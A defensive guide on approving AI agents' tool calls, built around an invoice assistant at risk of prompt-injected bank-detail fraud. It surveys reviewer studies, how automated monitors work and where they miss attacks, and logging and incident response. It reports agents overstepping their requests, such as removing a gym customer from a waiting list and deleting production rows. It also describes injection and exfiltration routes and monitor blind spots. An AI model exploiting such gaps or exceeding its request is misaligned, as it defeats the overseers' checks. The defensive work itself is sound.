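1. The model produces a call to that tool as usual.
2. The library records the call instead of running it, and stops the run.
3. The application receives the pending call and a saved copy of the run, which it can store for as long as the review takes.
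4. A person sees the tool's name and arguments, and accepts or rejects the call.
5. The application records the decision, then resumes the run from the saved copy.

The model doesn't control steps 2 to 5, so hidden text in an invoice can't prevent the pause, but a developer can. OpenAI's sample code prints the name of each pending tool and then approves the call automatically. The sample is only meant to show the mechanics, but if a developer copies it unchanged, each call will pause without anyone reviewing it.

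A check should be attached to the tool it protects. In OpenAI's library, checks on the user's input run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on the final output run only for the agent that produces it, so neither covers a tool call made by an agent in the middle. Some tools can't be paused for review. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* notes that the hosted version of its command-line tool doesn't support approvals, so operators who want to review commands have to run the tool on their own machines.

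The run usually continues after a reviewer rejects a tool call. Letta, which makes another agent library, lets the reviewer send feedback so that the agent can try a different approach, which is useful if the model simply made a mistake. But if hidden text led to the call, the model may propose a slightly different version that the reviewer also has to reject. Rejecting a call that could do serious damage should end the session, and someone should then investigate, because the call may be the first sign of a malicious file.

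### One approval for one exact call

Suppose a manager approves a change of bank details to account 77305516. If the software records only that she approved "a change of bank details", it could use her approval for any account number.

OpenAI's library avoids this by tying each approval to the identifier of a single call. It also has an "always approve" option, which applies the decision to every later call to the same tool during the run. A clerk who chooses it for a harmless email to a colleague also approves any later email to a stranger in that run. Operators should remove the option for any tool that sends or changes something.

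A stored call can be altered while it waits, even if it has an identifier. To catch this, the software can compute a fingerprint of the tool name and arguments that the reviewer saw, compute it again just before the tool runs, and refuse the call if the fingerprints differ. It should also delete the approval after one use.

Approvals should also expire, because the facts behind them can change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, warns that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision if the system checks permissions only when it starts. In one example in Cloudflare's developer documentation, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an expense claim waits up to seven days for approval. In another, the software sends a reminder after four hours and refers the claim to a manager after 24.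 For bank details, the end of the working day is a more sensible limit, and the software should reject any call that nobody has answered by then.

The software should ask again if any of these things change during the wait:

- **The arguments.** Even a corrected typing error in an account number needs a new decision.
- **The current record.** The manager agreed to replace one particular account with another. If the record now holds a third account, somebody else has changed it in the meantime. The database can enforce this by making the change only if the old value is still there.
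- **The tool.** OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with approvals that may wait a while, so that a changed prompt or tool definition doesn't cause errors when the run resumes. The same marker can trigger a new request for approval.
- **The people.** The requester or the approver may have lost the authority to make the change.

### What the agencies and vendors advise

Official advice ranges from reviewing everything to reviewing a short list of dangerous actions. OpenAI's safety guide for agent builders says users should confirm every operation, including reads, on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard that lets an assistant use tools provided by another program, called a server, which often belongs to another company.

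OpenAI wrote that guide for Agent Builder, which will be unavailable from 30 November 2026, according to a note added to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025). OpenAI's current documents recommend less review. Its MCP guide says that OpenAI's software requests approval by default before sending any data to a server, but developers can switch this off for servers they have come to trust. The guide still recommends approval for all sensitive actions. OpenAI's page on human review mentions cancellations, edits, shell commands and sensitive MCP actions.

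The six agencies recommend requiring approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, sending outbound network traffic or deleting critical records. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. But the same guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an assistant that can change bank details, even with approval. A company that makes only a few such changes a month would lose little by having staff make them directly in the supplier database.

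The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It recommends confirmation prompts for operations in general in one passage and for sensitive operations in another. It also says applications should show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent exfiltration. An earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2024), gave the same advice about inputs. Cloudflare recommends confirmation only for actions with meaningful consequences, such as payments, emails and data changes, and OpenRouter's *Tool Approval & State Persistence* has a similar list.

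Reviewing every tool call makes sense when an operator knows little about a server, because even a simple lookup gives the server's owner whatever the model put in the arguments. It makes much less sense for reads of the company's own files. Checking 200 invoices a week against their purchase orders takes about 400 reads. A reviewer asked to approve each read would see a file identifier and couldn't tell from it whether the PDF contained hidden text. These approvals would stop almost no attacks and could well make the reviewer less careful with the few calls that matter.

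OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes three approval settings that operators can apply to a whole ChatGPT workspace: ask every time, allow reads, or allow low-risk actions. A fourth, which allows all actions, is available only for some individual apps. "Allow low-risk actions" relies on the product's classification of which actions are low-risk, and this fits poorly with the agencies' advice that operators should decide. None of these settings covers Workspace Agents, which are custom agents within ChatGPT, because the person who builds each agent sets its approvals separately.

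### When a read sends data out

OpenAI's MCP guide gives an example of a harmful read. A web page contains instructions for the model to look up a customer in the company's records and then open a URL that includes the customer's email address. Opening the URL discloses the email address to the site's owner. Both tools only read, so a policy of reviewing only writes would miss the leak.

The agencies' list would cover it, because opening a web page creates outbound network traffic. The two positions are therefore closer than they appear, provided the operator sorts calls by where the data goes rather than by whether the tool is labelled "read".

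Search queries need the same care. A search for "Hartwell Packaging overdue £18,400" is harmless in the company's own index, but on a public search engine it reveals an unpaid bill to another company.

When a read does need approval, the reviewer must see the entire query or web address. A prompt that shows only "Open a page on example.com" leaves out the part that could contain the stolen data. Even the full address may not reveal the theft, since an attacker can have the data encoded as random-looking characters. A reviewer who can't explain what a long string in an address is for should reject the call.

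Where possible, it is better to design the task so that nobody has to make this decision. For a task that compares a public announcement with private customer records, OpenAI suggests using one request with only web search to collect the public facts, then passing them to a second request that can search only the internal records. Nobody has to inspect web addresses, because the request with web search cannot access the customer records.

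### A rule for sorting calls

An operator can decide whether most calls need review by asking whether staff can fully undo the effect, whether anything leaves the organisation, whether the session contains sensitive data, and whether an untrusted file has already entered the session.

Reversibility is the easiest of these to misjudge. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. That customer lost their place through what looks like a small edit. Similarly, the company can restore a supplier's old account number in seconds, but it may never recover a payment sent to the new one. The operator should therefore consider both whether staff can restore the record and what is likely to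 happen before anyone notices the change.

| Type of call | Before an untrusted file is read | After an untrusted file is read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads data and sends nothing outside | Run | Run |
| Makes a change that staff can fully undo | Run | Ask |
| Sends something outside from a session with no sensitive data | Run | Ask |
| Sends something outside from a session with sensitive data | Ask | Refuse |
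| Has a harmful effect that staff may be unable to undo | Ask | Refuse |

If a call fits more than one row of the table, the strictest result applies. Approval should never enable a tool that is disabled by the session's permissions. As a reasonable exception to the table, an internal email built from a fixed template and checked values can go to staff without approval.

Under the rules in the table, the system refuses the most dangerous calls once a session contains an untrusted file, rather than sending them for review, because the user can make the same request in a new session without the file. An operator whose product can't separate sessions could send these calls to a reviewer instead, but then the reviewer may be the only safeguard against a malicious file triggering a payment.

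Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post about the standard, describes labels that servers can attach to their tools to indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If a label is missing, the default is the riskier answer. These labels are a useful start for an operator's own list of tool calls to review, but a server can label a tool "read-only" even if it deletes files. The labels also don't show what a tool could do in combination with others.

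Rules based on a call's arguments can also be evaded. In one of OpenAI's code examples, the software asks for approval of an email only if the subject line contains the word "refund". The model writes the subject line, so an attacker could use hidden text to tell it to use a different word. A rule based on the recipient is harder to get around, because an attacker who wants stolen data has to have it sent somewhere they can read it.

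### The review screen for a change of bank details

Suppose a supplier called Hartwell Packaging emails a letter saying it has changed banks. The clerk calls the phone number already on file, and the supplier reads out the new account number. She starts a new session, types the request and selects the letter from a list. The company's software attaches the letter to the request so the reviewer can see it, but doesn't add it to the model's prompt.

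The assistant proposes the change, and the accounts manager sees this:

| On the screen | Example | Where the software gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Change bank details for Hartwell Packaging | The stored tool call |
| Old account | 41120938, used since March 2021 | The supplier database |
| New account | 77305516 | The stored tool call |
| Request | "Change Hartwell's account to 77305516", typed by the clerk at 10:40 | The session record |
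| Source passage | A picture of the paragraph in the letter, with the extracted text beside it | The original file |
| File's origin | Written outside the company; emailed from the supplier's usual address | The origin label |
| Untrusted files read in this session | None | The session record |
| Confirmation | The clerk called the number on file at 10:25, and the supplier read out 77305516 | The clerk's note |
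| Phone number last changed | March 2021 | The supplier database |
| Effect | Friday's payment of £18,400 will go to the new account | The payment software |
| Decision | Approve once, or reject, by 17:00 | The approval software |

The "approve" button should stay disabled until someone has entered the confirmation. The confirmation is the most important line on the screen because it can expose fraud that involves no prompt injection, such as an ordinary letter from a thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox. The agencies recommend confirming critical details against several sources. If a thief controls a mailbox, a letter, an invoice and a reply from it count as one source.

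The phone number must come from the supplier's record, since a thief would put their own number in the letter. The date the number last changed also matters, because a thief might first ask the company to update it, then send the new bank details a month later.

The manager can compare the picture with the extracted text to spot differences, such as a mismatched account number. The screen should mark the passage as an outsider's words, because it may contain a false deadline meant to hurry the manager.

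Suppose the screen instead shows only the model's summary: "Update Hartwell Packaging's bank details as described in its letter of 5 October. Approve?" This could be accurate even if the new account belongs to a thief. The manager can't see either account number, or whether anyone has called the supplier. If hidden text has influenced the model, the summary may also be false. It might, for example, describe the change as a correction to the supplier's address. A reviewer who sees only the summary can't independently check what the call would do.

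Developers can easily build an incomplete approval screen by accident. Cloudflare advises them to show all of an action's arguments, but its sample approval screen shows only an amount, a description and the requester's name. A developer who reused it for bank details would leave out both account numbers.

Some companies will let the assistant propose a new account number straight from a supplier's letter, despite the risk. Their software should search for that number in everything the assistant has read in the session. If the number appears only in the letter, the review screen should show this prominently. If it appears nowhere, the model has probably made it up or copied it wrongly. The search shows the reviewer where the number came from, but not which text led to the call.

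Ordinary software should display the review screen in plain text, outside the chat, so that the model can't change its layout or leave out a line. ChatGPT already has a similar safeguard for some financial transactions, which users must confirm one by one in a process that the financial provider controls, whatever app permissions they have saved, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. The page also warns that a chat message doesn't prove that a transaction went through. Similarly, the company should check the supplier database to see whether a bank-details change was made.

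### Who should review

Many products ask the user to approve tool calls. This is reasonable for an email to a colleague, because the user knows whether they asked for it, but it fails when the user isn't authorized to take the action. In one of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion, so it deletes the logs. Asking the insider to approve the deletion wouldn't have prevented it, because they had requested it.

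A reviewer should have the authority to carry out the action without the assistant. For bank details and payments, the reviewer should be someone other than the requester. If an action needs two approvals, the software has to check that they come from different people, as Cloudflare's sample code for several approvers does.

A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to judge a call. The accounts manager can judge whether Hartwell Packaging has really changed banks, but may not be able to tell whether a database command updates one supplier or all of them. A database administrator has the opposite difficulty. When a call raises both questions, both people should review it, or the developers should replace the general command with a tool that can update only one supplier at a time. Replacing the command is usually better because later reviewers no longer have to answer the technical question.

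Customers who use the assistant can approve actions that affect only their own accounts, but the operator's staff should approve anything that affects other people. The gym member might happily have approved the change that got them into a class, even though the customer it removed from the waiting list would not have agreed to it.

A small company may have only one person who understands supplier payments. The owner can still act as the second reviewer by calling the supplier, which requires no technical knowledge. Every operator should name a deputy for each reviewer. If a reviewer and their deputy are both away, the change should wait, even if this means paying a supplier late.

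## How many harmful tool calls do reviewers catch?

A good review screen gives the accounts manager the information she needs to spot a fraudulent change of bank details, but she still has to read it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how often people notice dangerous approval requests. Participants approved 86% of the dangerous requests.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt (a request to approve a command) showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer.

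The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

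If either a person or auto mode could stop a command, the two together would have blocked 943 (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were evidently harder for people to recognise too.

The 89.6% also depends on letting either reviewer veto a command. Suppose auto mode instead refers everything it blocks to a person, who makes the final decision. If people treated those commands as the testers did, they would stop only the 137 that both auto mode and the testers had blocked, or 13%. People might look harder at a command that software has already flagged, but an operator shouldn't assume they will.

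The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is usually called approval fatigue: people pay less attention as requests accumulate. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation for the missed commands, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of requests would solve only part of the problem.

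### How far to trust the result

Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that later versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic therefore had an interest in showing that the old default was worse. Still, modest bias in the choice of commands is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 13.6% and 89%.

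The test setting is a bigger problem, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Some may have reasonably assumed that the test environment was disposable. An accounts manager who approves three bank changes a month with her employer's money at stake should do better than 13.6%, but nobody has measured how much better.

The study was also about coding, not documents. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said it would soon make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans, and noted that its published data were specifically for Claude Code. An operator whose staff use these apps for documents should check which mode the apps are in. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones a business runs on).

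### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. OpenAI says its automated reviewer for Codex approves around 99% of the requests it handles.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

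Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But the higher rate suggests that people think harder about one decision on a whole task than about dozens of decisions on its steps. An operator using the plan-then-execute pattern could therefore ask the clerk to approve the plan before the assistant reads any invoices.

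Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

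This is weaker evidence than the tester study. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented no harm.

### Independent studies of people overseeing agents

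Other researchers have found higher catch rates, but still too low to rely on. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel, payments and private data. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

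People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven harmful actions. Most allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would probably welcome. They blocked about 68% of the other six.

For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred ten of them to the person, including all seven that went too far. People had the final say, and they approved 46.1% of those seven.

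A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the software asked them about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. Users given the choice seldom prohibit an action, so the operator should set the prohibitions.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps partly because they made at most 18 decisions, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were bad. Bad requests are rare in ordinary work, as they were in Anthropic's study. An operator can't do much about that, but it can write requests in plain language. Yan's simulation was also limited because it involved no real money or accounts, and no attacker caused the assistant to overreach.

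Plain language matters because many approval prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

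A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether the reviewer has caught the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced bugs. Some of the bugs passed the automatic checks, so people had to find them by reading or testing the code. They fixed 28 of 71 such bugs. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

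People did better immediately after a visible failure, catching 12 of 24 hidden bugs, but they caught only 1 of 11 if one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and people were checking finished work rather than approving actions. Still, the results suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly, which is discouraging for annual security training.

Professionals who use agents say much the same about themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Among those who answered the permissions questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so people are probably less careful than the figures suggest. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher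 privileges.

The problem is much older than language models. Dissanayake and colleagues trace it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which people supervise a machine that has taken over routine work but lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research described automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to browser warnings after repeated exposure (habituation) and that many users neither noticed nor understood Android permissions. Given this history, telling staff to be more careful is unlikely to achieve much.

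### How an automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process that a tool call goes through:

1. Fixed rules sort the call. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder need no review, and neither do specific actions that the user has chosen to allow.
2. A model acting as a fast filter checks everything else and answers yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
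3. If the filter flags the call, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
4. If the reviewer allows the call, it runs. If not, the main model receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

The extra reasoning in step 3 reduces false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the full process blocked 0.4%. However, the full process also missed more harmful calls than the filter alone.

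The reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the main model's explanations or the contents of files. Hidden text in an invoice therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and if the main model is misled, its explanations can't sway the reviewer. A separate check scans the files for injected instructions and adds a warning before the main model reads them.

Withholding the file prevents the reviewer from checking calls against it. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to update Hartwell Packaging's account from its letter, and the assistant proposes changing the number to 77305516. The call matches the request, so the reviewer has little reason to block it. The reviewer can't tell whether that number appears in the letter, and even if it could read the letter, it couldn't tell whether a thief had written it.

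OpenAI takes a similar approach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox's fixed limits on files and network access stay in place. This is sensible because the reviewer's mistakes matter only for the few actions those limits don't already settle.

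### What automated reviewers miss

Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the kind of action. Anthropic has tested auto mode in several ways, once with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

| Harmful actions tested | Who ran the test | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
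| Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | Apollo Research, for Anthropic | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | Anthropic | 17% |
| Actions following deliberately ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

The tests used different versions of auto mode, so small differences in the table mean little. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could easily be between 9% and 30%.

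Apollo also tested whether improvements to the reviewer carry over to new attacks. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved reviewer caught about half the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the separate set are more convincing, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied.

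Automated reviewers are weakest at judging what the user agreed to. Anthropic examined real dangerous actions that the reviewer had missed. In most of them, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. In an accounts department, a request to "sort out Hartwell's account" could cause the same confusion.

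In April 2026, Ji and colleagues tested auto mode with 128 requests that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. More than a third of the resulting changes were file edits, which auto mode doesn't review. Among the changes it did review, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers describe their workload as harder than Anthropic's and don't present their results as contradicting its figures. An operator should find out which tools its own reviewer skips. If a vague request could do damage, the operator should have staff choose the supplier and the type of change from a form.

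Reviewers also struggle when a call doesn't reveal its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that a command to run a script looks the same whether the script is harmless or deletes the user's work. They built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged a file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with their own system, Caper, harm occurred in 6.9%. Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy and shows its reviewer what changed.

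Caper's inventors built that benchmark, ran each task only once and used substitute models for both the agent and auto mode's reviewer, so the exact figures may not apply to the commercial product. The idea should still work well for supplier records, because software can apply a proposed change to a copy of the database and report, for example, that Friday's payment would go to a different account. Software can't fully simulate sending an email to an outsider, because the email's effect depends on what the recipient does with it.

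The main evidence on injected instructions is the Trajectory Labs evaluation discussed earlier, in which OpenAI's reviewer stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. An attacker may also be able to make the approval request itself misleading, whether a person or a program reviews it.

Letting the assistant retry after a block is convenient in coding, but it gives an attacker more chances. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is about 30%. The real figure is probably lower, since a reviewer that blocks a call once will often block a similar one. But an invoice assistant has few legitimate reasons to retry a blocked change to bank details, so a block by an automated reviewer should end the session, as a person's rejection does. The software shouldn't pass the call to a tired clerk for a final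 decision.

### Choosing between a person, a program and a prohibition

The people in Anthropic's study added almost nothing to auto mode because they had only the command to judge by, and the program had that too. A person is worth adding when they know, or can find out, something that the program can't. For example, the accounts manager can ask whether anyone has called Hartwell Packaging, which the program can't work out from the tool call.

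| Control | When to use it | Example for the invoice assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prohibition | The task doesn't need the action, or staff can do it safely another way | Changing bank details after reading an outside file |
| Automated reviewer | Calls are too frequent for anyone to read properly, and staff can undo mistakes | Tagging or filing invoices, if the company adds a tool for this |
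| Person | Calls are rare, and the decision depends on facts outside the system | An email to a supplier about a disputed delivery |
| Both, each with a veto | Calls are rare, and a mistake would be serious | Changing bank details in a session with no outside content |

A prohibition is the best choice wherever the work allows it, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode, for example, is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

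In the earlier example of 20 malicious invoices a year, the chance that at least one leads to a harmful call is about 56% without review. A human reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful calls lowers it to about 50%, and a program that catches 89% lowers it to about 8%. Turning the tool off reduces the chance to zero by that route. These rough estimates assume that the coding figures apply to invoices and that an attack good enough to mislead the assistant is no harder for the reviewer to catch, which is optimistic.

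When an operator uses both automated and human review, the automated reviewer should go first, and its decision to block a call should be final for that session. The person then sees only the calls that passed. The screen shouldn't show that an automated check approved the call, because research on automation bias suggests that people would rely on that approval. An operator without an automated reviewer can still have a person review rare actions, but it should prohibit more actions.

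No published catch rate applies to a particular company's accounts manager, but the company can measure hers by copying Anthropic's method. It can occasionally put a false change of bank details in her queue, set the software never to carry it out, and record whether she rejects it. The test should include a realistic flaw, such as a confirmation call to a number that changed last week. She should know that such tests happen, but not when. If she rejects all of the first 20, the company can be fairly confident that she misses fewer than about 15% of similar changes.

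## What should be logged, and what should be done once a malicious file has got through?

Even a company with strict permissions and careful reviewers should expect a malicious file to succeed occasionally, and may not notice for weeks. Companies often discover a false change of bank details only when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

Ordinary security logs may not help much once a malicious file has got through. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that when an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data, network monitoring shows an ordinary successful request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that a misused agent acts under a trusted identity, so its audit trail can look legitimate. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) says that indirect prompt injection often leaves few traces in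 conventional logs, and recommends tracking which data the AI system used.

### What the log must hold

| Record | What it tells an investigator |
| --- | --- |
| The original file and its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) | Which file it was, and where identical copies are |
| The extracted text and the extractor's version | What the model received, which may differ from the page |
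| The origin label | How the file arrived, and who released it from any hold |
| The full model input, with the versions of the model and the standing instructions | What else was in the prompt, and which rules applied |
| The raw model output | What the model answered or proposed |
| Every proposed tool call, with its arguments, the decision and who or what made it | What the model tried to do, and why the call was allowed or refused |
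| What ran, its result, and the old value of any record it changed | What actually happened, and how to reverse it |
| The session's identifier, and those of any documents or notes it wrote | Where the file's text may have gone next |

Most of these records appear in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, or in the logging advice of the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre. The Centre also lists changes to permissions and connectors, which can explain why a call that used to fail now works. But it identifies retrieved documents only by an identifier, path or web address. This isn't quite enough for a document assistant, because the file at that address, or the extractor, may have changed since.

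Investigators also can't count on reproducing the incident. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping the raw output because a model generally won't produce exactly the same answer twice, even from the same input. If someone gives the invoice to the assistant again and nothing happens, that is weak evidence that the invoice was harmless.

Full logs can get large, partly because each call to the model usually includes everything that came before it. Suppose a session reads 20 invoices one at a time, each with 5 kilobytes of text. The first invoice goes to the model 20 times, the second 19 times, and so on, so the full log holds 1,050 kilobytes of invoice text. Storing each invoice's text once and recording which prompts included it takes about 100 kilobytes.

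The assistant must not be able to change its own log. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The assistant's search tool shouldn't have access to the logs either, since they contain the text of every malicious file the assistant has read. That text can also mislead an AI tool that an investigator uses to analyse the logs, so the tool should run in isolation and be unable to send or change anything.

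An operator using a commercial assistant may get only some of these records, so it should ask for a sample export before signing the contract. The contract should state who supplies what during an incident.

### Failed and refused calls

Tool calls that the software refused deserve attention even though they had no effect. David C notes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends giving priority to cases in which a guardrail was triggered or a human reviewer denied an action.

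Suppose the supplier database rejects three attempts to change bank details in one week, each in a different clerk's session, and all three sessions had read invoices from the same sender. A report that groups refusals by user would show three clerks with one error each. Grouping them by the files in the prompt would reveal the common sender.

Many failed calls have innocent causes, such as a mistyped file identifier or an expired login. A lack of failures is only mildly reassuring, since attackers can test their attacks elsewhere first.

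### A rule for detecting data theft

The records above are enough for a simple detection rule that raises an alert when a session has read an untrusted file, or something derived from one, and the model later proposes a call that would send data outside the company. The rule should include refused calls and treat links and image addresses in the assistant's answers as outbound calls.

Whoever handles the alert should first check whether the destination appears in the file but not in anything the user typed. That pattern strongly suggests an attack, but it also occurs in one of the most likely false alarms, when a clerk asks the assistant to query an invoice and the assistant takes the reply address from the page. Payment links printed on genuine bills and weekly summaries sent to an outside accountant will also cause false alarms. As origin labels spread through a company's documents, more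 ordinary email will meet the rule's conditions.

The company can exempt the accountant if an administrator has fixed the address and the email uses a set template, but it shouldn't exempt every known supplier.

Alerts should be rare for the invoice assistant because its permissions already block most of these calls. An operator whose assistant has looser permissions should run the rule on a month of old logs and count the alerts before relying on it. The rule won't detect an attack that only changes a figure, because such an attack sends nothing outside the company.

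### The privacy cost of full prompts

A complete log contains a copy of everything the assistant reads, including CVs, bank details and whatever staff type into it, so a thief who gets the log may not need to attack the assistant.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests that operators store either a hash of each prompt with the time, user and model, or a redacted version, if full prompts are too sensitive to keep. Both options lose evidence. A hash can confirm that a prompt exactly matched a text the investigator already has, but it can't reveal an unknown instruction. Redaction may remove the account number an investigator needs. Operators can reduce that problem by using software that replaces each account number with the same code wherever it appears, and storing the key separately.

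Most operators would probably do better to keep the full text for a limited time and let very few people read it. Access could require an open investigation and a second person's agreement, with a record of each search. The Coalition for Secure AI advises setting retention goals when designing the system. Thirty days is too short for invoices, because a supplier with 30-day payment terms may not complain until the second month. A reasonable starting point would be to keep the full text for 90 days, then keep hashes, labels and tool-call records without the personal details for another year. When an incident begins, the company should stop automatic deletion for the sessions involved.

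### The order of response

Official guidance for this stage is new. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, says that the general incident guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is written without assuming that defenders use AI. NIST's separate profile for AI would ask organisations to decide in advance when to disable an AI system's autonomy, according to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). NIST still listed that profile as a draft in August 2026.

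The published advice also differs on what to do first. The Coalition for Secure AI lists forensic copies before containment, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts stopping ongoing harm first, using steps that staff can reverse. A company can follow both by switching tools off immediately, which destroys no evidence, and making copies before it deletes or resets anything. If money has already gone to a thief, someone should call the bank while others start on these steps.

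1. **Suspend the affected tools.** In the invoice example, these are the tools that send email and change bank details. The company should disable them for everyone, because other clerks' sessions may have read the same file, and cancel any approvals still waiting. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends containing the smallest unit possible, such as one external service or writes to memory, so that unaffected work can continue. If nobody yet knows which tools are affected, it is safer to suspend them all.
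2. **Isolate the file.** Staff should move the original to storage that the assistant can't search, then find and block identical copies by their hash. An attacker can defeat a hash match by changing one character, so staff should also hold recent files from the same sender.
3. **Revoke credentials.** This means every credential the assistant could reach, including passwords written in documents it opened. Turning off the email tool doesn't stop a thief who has copied its access token and is using it from another computer.
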